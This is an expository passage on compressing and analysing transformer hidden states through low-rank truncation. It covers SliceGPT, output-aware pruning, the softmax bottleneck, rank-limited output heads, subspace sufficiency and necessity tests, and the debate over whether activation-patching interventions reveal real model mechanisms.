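*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test of truncation by variance. It compresses language models by removing the lowest-variance directions from the hidden states at every block.

Their method relies on the fact that a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Between blocks, many transformers divide each hidden state by its length. For a token matrix X and a rotation matrix Q,

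norm(XQ)Qᵀ = norm(X).

One can therefore rotate the hidden states and build the reverse rotation into the next weight matrix without changing what the model computes. Ashkboos and colleagues choose the rotation so that the new coordinates are principal components. They then delete the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, which shortens the hidden states. Each block has its own rotation, so the skip connections need an extra matrix to convert from one rotation to the next.

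To find the directions, they run a set of texts through the model, add up

C = Σ xxᵀ

over the normalised hidden states x, and keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They don't subtract the mean. Normalising first means that a massive activation can't dominate C merely through its length. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Directions removed | OPT 125M | OPT 66B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
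|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27.64 | 9.33 | 5.47 | 3.32 |
| 10% | 29.34 | 9.43 | 5.89 | 3.69 |
| 20% | 34.26 | 9.57 | 6.64 | 4.25 |
| 30% | 43.98 | 9.85 | 8.12 | 5.05 |

Removing 30% of the dimensions raises perplexity by about 6% in OPT 66B but by 52% in Llama 2 70B, so a model's size alone doesn't determine how many directions can be removed without much harm. OPT 125M has 768 dimensions, like GPT-2, and keeps about 538 of them. Its perplexity rises by 59%, which is a large increase but much milder than what Salfati found with 256 dimensions.

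For some purposes, the damage is also smaller than perplexity suggests. With a quarter of the directions removed, Llama 2 70B kept 96% of its average accuracy on five common-sense tests, and OPT 66B kept 99%.

### Weighting variance by sensitivity

SliceGPT minimises the squared length of what it removes, so it treats errors of the same size as equally harmful, whatever their direction. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) instead derives a criterion from the model's predictions.

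Let pᵥ be the probability that the original model gives to token v, and p̂ᵥ the probability after an error e changes one hidden state from x to x + e. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the prediction has changed:

D(e) = Σᵥ pᵥ log(pᵥ/p̂ᵥ).

It is zero when e = 0 and never negative. Its slope at e = 0 must therefore be zero as well, and for small errors the quadratic term dominates:

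D(e) ≈ ½ eᵀHe,

where H is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. Removing a direction u of length 1 produces the error e = −(u · x)u, so

D ≈ ½ (u · x)² (uᵀHu).

Now average over many tokens. If C is the average of xxᵀ, and a single average H replaces the separate matrix for each token, the result is

average D ≈ ½ (uᵀCu)(uᵀHu).

Here uᵀCu is the average squared activation along u, and uᵀHu is the sensitivity along u. This makes Salfati's product precise, except that C includes the mean. To remove k directions at once, one puts them in the columns of a matrix U and minimises

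Tr(UᵀCU UᵀHU).

If H is the identity matrix, all directions are equally sensitive and the criterion reduces to the one in SliceGPT.

At the last layer, and ignoring the final normalisation, H has a form that is easy to interpret. If Eᵥ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token v, then

uᵀHu = Σᵥ pᵥ (Eᵥ · u − m)², where m = Σᵥ pᵥ Eᵥ · u.

The sensitivity of a direction u is the variance of Eᵥ · u over tokens v drawn from the model's own prediction. A direction is sensitive if moving along it changes the scores of likely tokens by different amounts. If moving along it raises all scores equally, or affects only very unlikely tokens, the prediction hardly changes.

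The direction with the most variance can be the safe one to drop. Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two numbers, a and b, and the model chooses between two tokens. The first token's score minus the second's is 0.1a + b. Four equally common inputs have the hidden states (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The average of a² is 9 and the average of b² is 1, so the a direction holds 90% of the variance.

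| Direction dropped | Variance lost | Sensitivity | Estimated divergence | Actual divergence | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90% | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 of 4 |
| b | 10% | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.109 | 2 of 4 |

For the input (−3, 1), the lead is −0.3 + 1 = 0.7. Removing a raises it to 1, so the model still chooses the first token, but removing b lowers it to −0.3, so the model switches to the second. SliceGPT would keep a and drop b, which does about twelve times as much damage as dropping a and keeping b. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks was like b, with little variance but a strong effect on its output.

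Minimising the criterion is difficult when k is large. Thrash and colleagues use a shortcut: they compute the eigenvectors of

τC + H/τ

with the k smallest eigenvalues, for five values of τ, and keep whichever set gives the lowest value of the criterion. A large τ puts almost all the weight on variance and a small τ on sensitivity. For a single direction, the best possible τ gives the exact solution. For more, the method minimises an upper bound. Spending 10,000 further optimisation steps on the criterion barely changed the results for Llama 3.1 8B, so this shortcut seems to cost little.

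The other approximations may matter more. The quadratic formula holds only for small errors, and removing 30% of the directions at every block causes larger ones. The derivation also ignores how errors at different tokens and layers combine. Averaging H loses the connection between a token's activation and its sensitivity, so the criterion would count a direction as important even if it were active only on tokens where it makes no difference. Thrash and colleagues checked part of the approximation in Llama 3.2 3B. When they varied the direction of the error but kept its size fixed, errors with a larger estimated effect generally caused a larger divergence.

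### Gains from taking sensitivity into account

Thrash and colleagues compared their method with SliceGPT on five chat models. The table shows results for two of them. Divergence is an average over WikiText-2, and the GSM8K score is the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Directions removed | Divergence, SliceGPT | Divergence, output-aware | GSM8K, SliceGPT | GSM8K, output-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
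| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0 | 0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 2.01 | 1.43 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | none | 0 | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 10% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 30% | 1.05 | 0.89 | 42.2 | 47.5 |

A divergence of 0.75 means that, for tokens drawn from the original model's predictions, the truncated model's probability is typically lower by a factor of about 2.1. At 0.40, the factor is 1.5. The output-aware method gave lower divergence and perplexity for every model at every rate. For Llama 3.2 3B, the largest reported difference in perplexity was at the 30% rate, where perplexity rose from 11.8 to 57.2 with SliceGPT and to 30.1 with the output-aware method.

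The gains on GSM8K are smaller. The difference of 1.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B at 10% is about the standard error of a single score on a test of this size (1,319 problems). But the output-aware method scored higher in all twelve GSM8K comparisons, over three models and four rates, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The GSM8K and divergence results also come from different truncated models, because Thrash and colleagues chose the directions using chat examples for GSM8K and educational web pages for the divergence.

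The results depend considerably on the text used to choose directions. With RedPajama, a more varied collection, the divergence of Llama 3.1 8B at 10% was 0.55 for SliceGPT and 0.45 for the output-aware method. The output-aware method thus reduced divergence by 19% instead of 46%, mostly because SliceGPT did much better. Part of the original gap therefore came from text that was particularly unsuitable for choosing directions by variance.

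These results are also evidence against equal sensitivity, at least in the models tested. If H were a multiple of the identity, the two methods would choose the same directions. Salfati tested only GPT-2, and only along its principal components.

Choosing the directions better recovers only a small part of the loss. With 30% of its directions removed, Llama 3.1 8B loses 30.2 points on GSM8K instead of 32.5. An even better method of choosing might recover more, but the model may also need most of its directions.

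### Why predicting words takes more directions

The bound of K − 1 directions keeps classification simple, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it exceeds d, the width of the hidden state, so the output can depend on every direction.

A single prediction may depend on only a few directions in the hidden representation. If only ten tokens are plausible after a given text, nine directions are enough to reproduce their relative probabilities. But distinguishing the ten tokens that are plausible after another text may take nine other directions. A fixed projection has to keep the directions needed for every text it should predict well. That takes few directions for film reviews followed by "Sentiment:", where the next word is always one of the same two, but many for ordinary text, where it can be almost any word in the language.

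Measurements on large models fit this account. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the part of the hidden state most closely tied to the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, however wide the model was. Interfering with the remaining directions, which varied little between prompts, still damaged the text the models went on to write. These directions have little direct effect on the next token, but later layers and later tokens depend on them.

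Guda also found that the direction of the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Variance still mattered in these models. Disrupting the highest-variance directions near the prediction changed the output immediately, while disrupting the next group changed it only several tokens later.

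The limit of d directions is known as the softmax bottleneck. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, derived it by imagining a matrix A with one row for every possible context and one column for every token. Its entries are the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities. A model's own matrix of scores is HEᵀ, where the rows of H are final hidden states and E is the unembedding matrix. Because each hidden state has d numbers, HEᵀ has rank at most d. Softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row, which can change the rank by at most one. So if

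d < rank(A) − 1,

the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are.

The limit is visible from outside a model. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) points out that the score vectors lie in a space of only d dimensions, which leaks information about models that people can use only through an online service.

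Yang, Dai and colleagues suspected that the rank of A is very high for natural language, since the words that can follow "north" differ between an article on world politics and a textbook on American history. They couldn't measure the rank because nobody knows the true probabilities, so they tested the idea indirectly by averaging the probabilities from several softmax functions, which removes the limit on rank. On the Penn Treebank, this lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement fits their hypothesis, although averaging several predictions may also help for other reasons.

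If only the most likely token's probability has to be right, a two-dimensional hidden state is enough in principle. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves this by placing the unembedding vectors of all tokens at different points on a circle. A hidden state that points towards one of these vectors gives that token the highest score. Lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability smoothly from 1/V towards 1, where V is the vocabulary size, so some length gives exactly the right probability. The paper also cites a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends this to several of the most likely tokens.

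This wouldn't work in practice, though. With 50,000 tokens evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring vectors are so close that the hidden state would need a length of about 127 million for a token's score to exceed its neighbours' by 1. The second- and third-ranked tokens would also always be the top token's neighbours on the circle. So the proof doesn't show that an existing model, with its own unembedding matrix, could work with only two directions.

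### Limiting the rank of the output head

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, tested how many directions of the final hidden state a model's output head needs. They froze several pretrained models and trained new heads on about 150 million tokens. Each head had the form AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so it could use only r directions. Perplexity was noticeably worse when r was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model.

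These heads learned which directions to use, so the threshold doesn't depend on variance. It also doesn't depend on reproducing the original head accurately. Pythia-1B's performance began to drop only at ranks where even the best approximation of the original head would have a relative error above 0.6. GPT-2's 768 dimensions are already below the threshold, which suggests that its output needs all of them.

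Godey and Artzi instead limited the rank of the head from the beginning of training. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same 4,096-dimensional transformer, but the head's rank varied from 32 to 4,096. The table shows perplexity on LAMBADA, a collection of passages whose last word the model has to predict, and average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests.

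| Rank of head | LAMBADA perplexity | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 406.6 | 42.0% |
| 128 | 73.2 | 46.3% |
| 512 | 43.3 | 49.2% |
| 1,024 | 38.1 | 50.4% |
| 4,096 | 37.3 | 50.8% |

Guessing would give about 29% on the multiple-choice tests, so the model with a rank-32 head keeps about 60% of the full model's advantage over guessing, although its perplexity is eleven times as high. If a drop of up to five percentage points in accuracy is acceptable, rank 128 looks sufficient, but perplexity at that rank is still almost twice as high as at full rank. The multiple-choice tests only require the right answer to score above a few others, while perplexity depends on the probability of the correct word among all 49,152 tokens.

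In both experiments, results improve little beyond a rank of about 1,000, but this doesn't show that language itself requires that many directions. Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow head also makes learning harder. During training, the loss produces a correction for every token's score, but the rest of the network receives only the part that fits into the head's r directions. In existing models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the head removed 95% to 99% of the correction's length. A model with a rank-32 head may therefore predict badly because it has learned less, even if 32 directions could express better predictions.

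They demonstrate the problem with an artificial language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. Two dimensions would be enough to represent it perfectly. Yet the language became harder for a transformer with 576 dimensions to learn as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols the transformer failed at every learning rate tested. The models with frozen layers avoid part of this problem because only the head is trained, so they are the better evidence for how many directions of a finished hidden state are useful.

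It is still unclear how much the bottleneck limits current models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes it as partly limiting what models can express in practice. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, found evidence that other limits matter more. Izzo counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 strings in the Pythia models' training data, then fit a score matrix of rank 2,560, the width of Pythia-2.8B, directly to these frequencies. The matrix matched them far better than even the largest fully trained Pythia model did.

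The comparison favours the fitted matrix, because each string gets its own 2,560 freely chosen numbers, whereas a transformer has to compute them from the text. Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training, and Izzo leaves open whether the low rank would persist with many more strings. Long strings may also make the task easier, because many are followed by the same token every time, and the circle construction shows that such predictions need very few dimensions. Fitting the matrix separately to short strings, which many different words can follow, would be a harder test of whether 2,560 directions are enough.

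## Subspaces that suffice and subspaces that are necessary

If a model still works when only a few directions are kept, those directions are sufficient. They may not be necessary, because other directions may serve the same function. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, therefore tests each subspace both by keeping only that subspace and by removing only that subspace. Destroying performance can require removing many more dimensions than are needed to preserve it.

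### Directions that vary and affect the output

Schiffman's method ranks directions by variance and sensitivity together, as the pruning criterion of Thrash and colleagues does. It has four steps:

1. Collect the hidden states of N inputs at one layer, subtract their mean, and stack them as the rows of an N-by-d matrix H.
2. For each input, compute the gradients of K task outputs, such as the scores of the possible answers, with respect to the hidden state. Stack them as the rows of a matrix J with NK rows and d columns.
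3. Compute the SVD HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ. Each entry of HJᵀ is the product of one hidden state and one gradient, so a direction contributes much only if the states vary along it and the outputs respond to it.
4. Take the first r columns of U and map them back to the space of hidden states. The columns of HᵀUᵣ span the subspace, and P is the perpendicular projection onto it.

The keep-only test replaces h, measured from the mean, with Ph, and the removal test replaces it with h − Ph. Schiffman counts a subspace as necessary if removing it lowers performance to about chance.

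If the outputs are equally sensitive to all directions, the method reduces to PCA. For a single output with the same gradient w everywhere, HJᵀ is Hw times a row of ones, so the first direction is

HᵀHw.

If w comes from a least-squares fit to two class labels, this is the difference between the class means.

The SVD only gives candidate subspaces, which can fail the tests. In the earlier example with hidden states (±3, ±1) and the score 0.1a + b, HᵀH has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, so the method gives the direction (3.6, 4), a mixture of a and b. Keeping only this direction changes two of the four answers.

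### Three dimensions for a Markov chain

The simplest task uses sequences of four symbols arranged in a cycle. Each symbol repeats with probability 0.75, and otherwise the next symbol in the cycle follows. The best possible accuracy is 0.75, and guessing gives 0.25. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional hidden states, and they all scored 0.748. They still scored 0.748 when only three dimensions of the hidden states were kept, and between 0.237 and 0.261 when those three were removed.

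Three also matches the algebra of linear heads, which need at most K − 1 = 3 directions to choose among K = 4 possible answers.

In a larger set of 12 models, removing a random three-dimensional subspace left accuracy at 0.75. This is a weak control because three random directions out of 64 account for about 5% of the variance on average, while the first three principal components account for 89%. A fairer control would remove other directions with as much variance, but the remaining 61 components account for only 11% in total.

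Reaching 99.9% of the energy (the sum of squared singular values) takes three or four of the method's directions but 43 to 46 principal components. This difference is due more to the cutoff than to PCA. The first three principal components pass both tests and span almost exactly the same subspace as the method's first three directions. The other 40 or so only account for variance that hardly affects the output. Choosing a rank by its share of variance had the same problem in Harley and colleagues' image classifier.

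The three original models use different subspaces, with angles of 76 to 89 degrees between them. Their average overlap is about 0.03, slightly less than the 3/64 ≈ 0.05 expected for random subspaces. Yet the coordinates within the three models' subspaces carry nearly the same information, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.999 after the best linear matching. A projection fitted to one model would therefore be useless in another, even though both need three dimensions.

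Schiffman also fitted a linear map that predicts each model's next three coordinates from its current ones. The map's eigenvalues closely match those of the chain. The match is good evidence that the subspace represents the current symbol, but weaker evidence that the model computes the chain's dynamics there. Any coordinates that cleanly encode the current symbol would give the same eigenvalues, because the data determine which symbol tends to follow.

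### Redundancy in modular addition

The two tests differ most clearly in transformers that learn to add two numbers modulo 53. Schiffman trained three two-layer models on half of the 2,809 possible sums. The models first memorised these sums, while their accuracy on the other sums stayed near chance until about epoch 800, when it rose abruptly. A compact subspace that passed both tests appeared at the same time.

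In this subspace, the models represent answers as positions on circles. A circle with frequency k, which Schiffman calls a mode, places the answer c at

(cos(2πkc/53), sin(2πkc/53)).

A linear readout can then give each candidate answer c′ the score cos(2πk(c − c′)/53), which is highest when c′ = c. Each of the 26 modes has two dimensions, and in principle any one of them is enough to find the answer.

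As training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, the subspace grew from about 15 to about 50 dimensions, and the number of modes approached 26. The number of sufficient dimensions stayed stable, but the number whose removal destroyed performance rose sharply. When Schiffman switched weight decay off at epoch 900, the subspace stayed compact.

A penalty on squared weights can make a representation larger, because the penalty is smaller when many modes each contribute a little. Suppose the correct answer needs a lead of 1 and each mode contributes its strength α to that lead. One mode with α = 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1. Two modes with α = 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and m equal modes have a total penalty of 1/m. This assumes that different modes use nearly separate weights.

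A keep-only rank sweep can't detect this redundancy. The table shows an idealised model without noise, in which every active mode works perfectly on its own.

| Active modes | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions to remove before the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 26 | 2 | 52 |

When a sweep adds one mode at a time, all three models reach full accuracy at rank 2, and their curves are identical from that rank on. Removing a subspace means keeping only its complement. A sweep that always starts with the most important directions never does this, so it doesn't test what the other directions could do alone.

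Different modes are uncorrelated across the 53 answers, so each one adds two dimensions of variance. PCA would show these added dimensions, but not that they are redundant. If the modes were exact copies, as in (y, y), they would lie on one line, and removing that line would remove both copies.

Real models need more than one mode. With a single mode, the correct answer scores 1 and its closest competitor scores 0.993, so a little noise is enough to cause a mistake. Schiffman counted dimensions as sufficient if keeping only them left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the full model's, and as necessary if removing them reduced accuracy to 2/53 or less. At epoch 2,000, ten dimensions were sufficient and 18 were necessary, on average.

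Both numbers depend on the order in which directions are added or removed. Taking the same directions in random order, Schiffman needed 44 to preserve performance and 49 to destroy it. Late in training, some subspaces had as many as 68 dimensions. But with 53 possible answers and a linear readout, removing the 52 directions that determine the score differences always makes the model give the same answer to every input. The highest counts therefore reflect the order in which the method takes directions as well as the model's redundancy.

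### Agreement and names in six language models

Schiffman next tested whether language models choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The key to the cabinets is". The other noun in the prompt always had the opposite number. The output was the combined score of "are" and "were" minus that of "is" and "was". Performance is the probability that a prompt with a plural subject gets a higher output than one with a singular subject, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a complete reversal. Schiffman extracted one direction from a late layer of each model. The last column shows performance after reversing the hidden state along that direction.

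| Model | Layer | Full state | Only the direction | Direction removed | Direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.934 | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.921 | 0.975 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
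| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

Keeping only the direction improves all six models, much as truncation sometimes did for Llama 2. Removing it pushes performance well below chance, so the other directions must still contain information about number, probably that of the distracting noun, which then determines the verb. The models therefore need this direction to make the verb agree with the right noun.

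It is not very surprising that one direction is enough, because the task has a single output and the layers are close to it. In GPT-2 Large, the remaining step is linear, so the method can find only one direction. In the other five models, the remaining steps include nonlinear ones, but the second direction still has at most 1/40 of the first's energy.

For the same prompts, positions along the direction also correlate at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families, and the correlations stay positive after correcting for the grammatical number of both nouns.

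In a second task, the dimensions that were sufficient were not necessary. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the last token, between 7 and 21 dimensions were sufficient in all six models, with a performance of 1.000 on the same scale, but removing them still left performance between 0.80 and 1.00.

Schiffman then truncated the hidden states of two tokens at once, the repeated name and the last token, each at its own layer. The table gives the total number of dimensions across both tokens. The middle column shows how many dimensions preserve the answer when kept and reverse it when flipped. The next column also requires that removing them lowers performance to 0.55 or less.

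| Model | Sufficient | Sufficient and necessary | After removal, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 16 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 49 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 23 | 62 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 143 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51 | 108 | 0.68 |

Destroying the behaviour takes two to six times as many dimensions as preserving it. Sufficiency also carries over better than necessity to new sentences and names, where keeping the larger subspaces still gives at least 0.998, but removing them no longer brings most of the models close to chance.

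A keep-only test can mislead about which directions a model needs. In Llama 3.1, keeping only 67 principal components preserves the behaviour as well as keeping only Schiffman's 67 directions, with performance at 1.00 in both cases. Removing the principal components also leaves performance at 1.00, but removing Schiffman's directions lowers it to 0.55.

### Do successful interventions reveal a mechanism?

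Even a subspace that passes both tests may not be the one the model normally uses. The main dispute concerns activation patching, which replaces part of one input's activation with the corresponding part from another. Researchers can train a direction until swapping the value along it gives the answer they want. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can work by activating a normally inactive pathway.

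Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed but is always 0. The third passes the input to the output.

If x = 1 and we replace the hidden state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from x = 5, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as intended. This component varies with x only because of the first unit, which has no effect on the output. The swap changes the output by changing the second unit, which normally stays constant as x varies.

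The table compares this direction with two others, including the one that Schiffman's formula HᵀHw gives for this network. Each cell shows the hidden state and the output.

| Direction | Swap in x = 5 | Keep only the direction | Remove the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) → 5 | (0, 0, 1) → 1 | (1, 0, 0) → 0 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) → 5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) → 1 | (0.5, −0.5, 1) → 0 |
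| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) → 5 | (1, 0, 1) → 1 | (0, 0, 0) → 0 |

All three directions pass every test, so sufficiency and necessity together don't single out one of them. Only the last direction always produces states that the network could reach by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction inside a feed-forward layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task. Swapping along it reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%, and swapping the whole layer's activations slightly increased the lead. A trained direction in a layer with random weights had an even stronger effect. This is the best evidence that a swap can succeed without reflecting anything the model has learned.

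In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such cases illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good description of a representation may well include some of them. They also consider the evidence weak, because the swap in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component rarely decides an answer alone, and that three components with this effect would be enough to do so.

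Wu and colleagues also argue that the third unit of the small network, which is supposed to be the genuine one, would fail the test for illusions. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the result depends on the vector's length. Rescaled to length 1, the vector gives 5, and so does the rescaled remainder of (1, 1, 0)/√2, because both point along (0, 2, 1). With rescaling, both directions pass the test, and without it the supposedly genuine one does worse (1.8 against 2.6). Their conclusion therefore holds for this network, but their calculation only partly explains why.

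Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating the coordinates exchanges the roles of the directions. For real models, they rely on the boundaries between components and consider it implausible that every feed-forward layer between two communicating components takes part in the task. That is reasonable, but establishing it requires evidence about the rest of the model, which a successful swap doesn't provide.

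### Truncation can also activate unused pathways

Truncation is less exposed to this problem than patching with trained directions. Suppose a direction u is strictly dormant, so every hidden state has the same value along it. Principal components with nonzero variance are then perpendicular to u, and truncating to them around the mean leaves the value along u unchanged. The same is true of Schiffman's subspaces, because they consist of combinations of centred hidden states. But training a projection can mix in any direction that helps, including u. Makelov and colleagues also extend their concern to interventions that subtract a direction, as a removal test does.

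The protection doesn't cover pathways that respond to unusual combinations of values. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that common interventions often produce activations unlike any natural ones. They call this change harmless if later computation ignores it and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, and they stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

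Their example of a hidden pathway also works for truncation. A small network has four inputs and three units:

- unit 1: ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2: ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The model predicts class A if the units add up to more than 0. Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 3 is 0 for all four states. The table shows the values of the three units when we keep only the direction (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, with and without the mean.

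| Input | Original units | Direction only | Direction plus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first state | (0.25, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.125, 0, 0) |
| A, second state | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.125, 0, 0) |
| B, both states | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Both truncations classify everything correctly, but in the one without the mean, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. Removing the direction makes the network answer B every time, so this direction also passes both tests. Keeping the mean avoids the problem here because h₃ stays at its usual value of 1. Schiffman's tests on language models also keep the mean, whereas per-input truncation of a token matrix usually doesn't subtract the mean before truncating.

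The claim that one dimension is enough to get the right answers doesn't depend on which unit produces them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, similarly suggest that unusual computation may be acceptable when the claim is only that a subspace is sufficient. Unusual computation does matter when someone infers from the truncated model how the original works.

Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models to measure how often interventions use the wrong pathway. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", directions trained with easily detectable pathways present relied mostly on those pathways in 81% to 100% of successful swaps. These swaps tended to produce states closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did, so measuring distance from natural states didn't expose them.

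The problem looked rare in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units leaving their natural range. The exception occurred in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the direction it would normally find or the top principal component. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of the 154 successful interventions then showed signs of an unnatural pathway.

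Their check detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which single units left their natural range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unusual. PCA truncation around the mean leaves each component at either its original value or its average, so anything unusual about the truncated state lies in the combination, which the check rarely detected.
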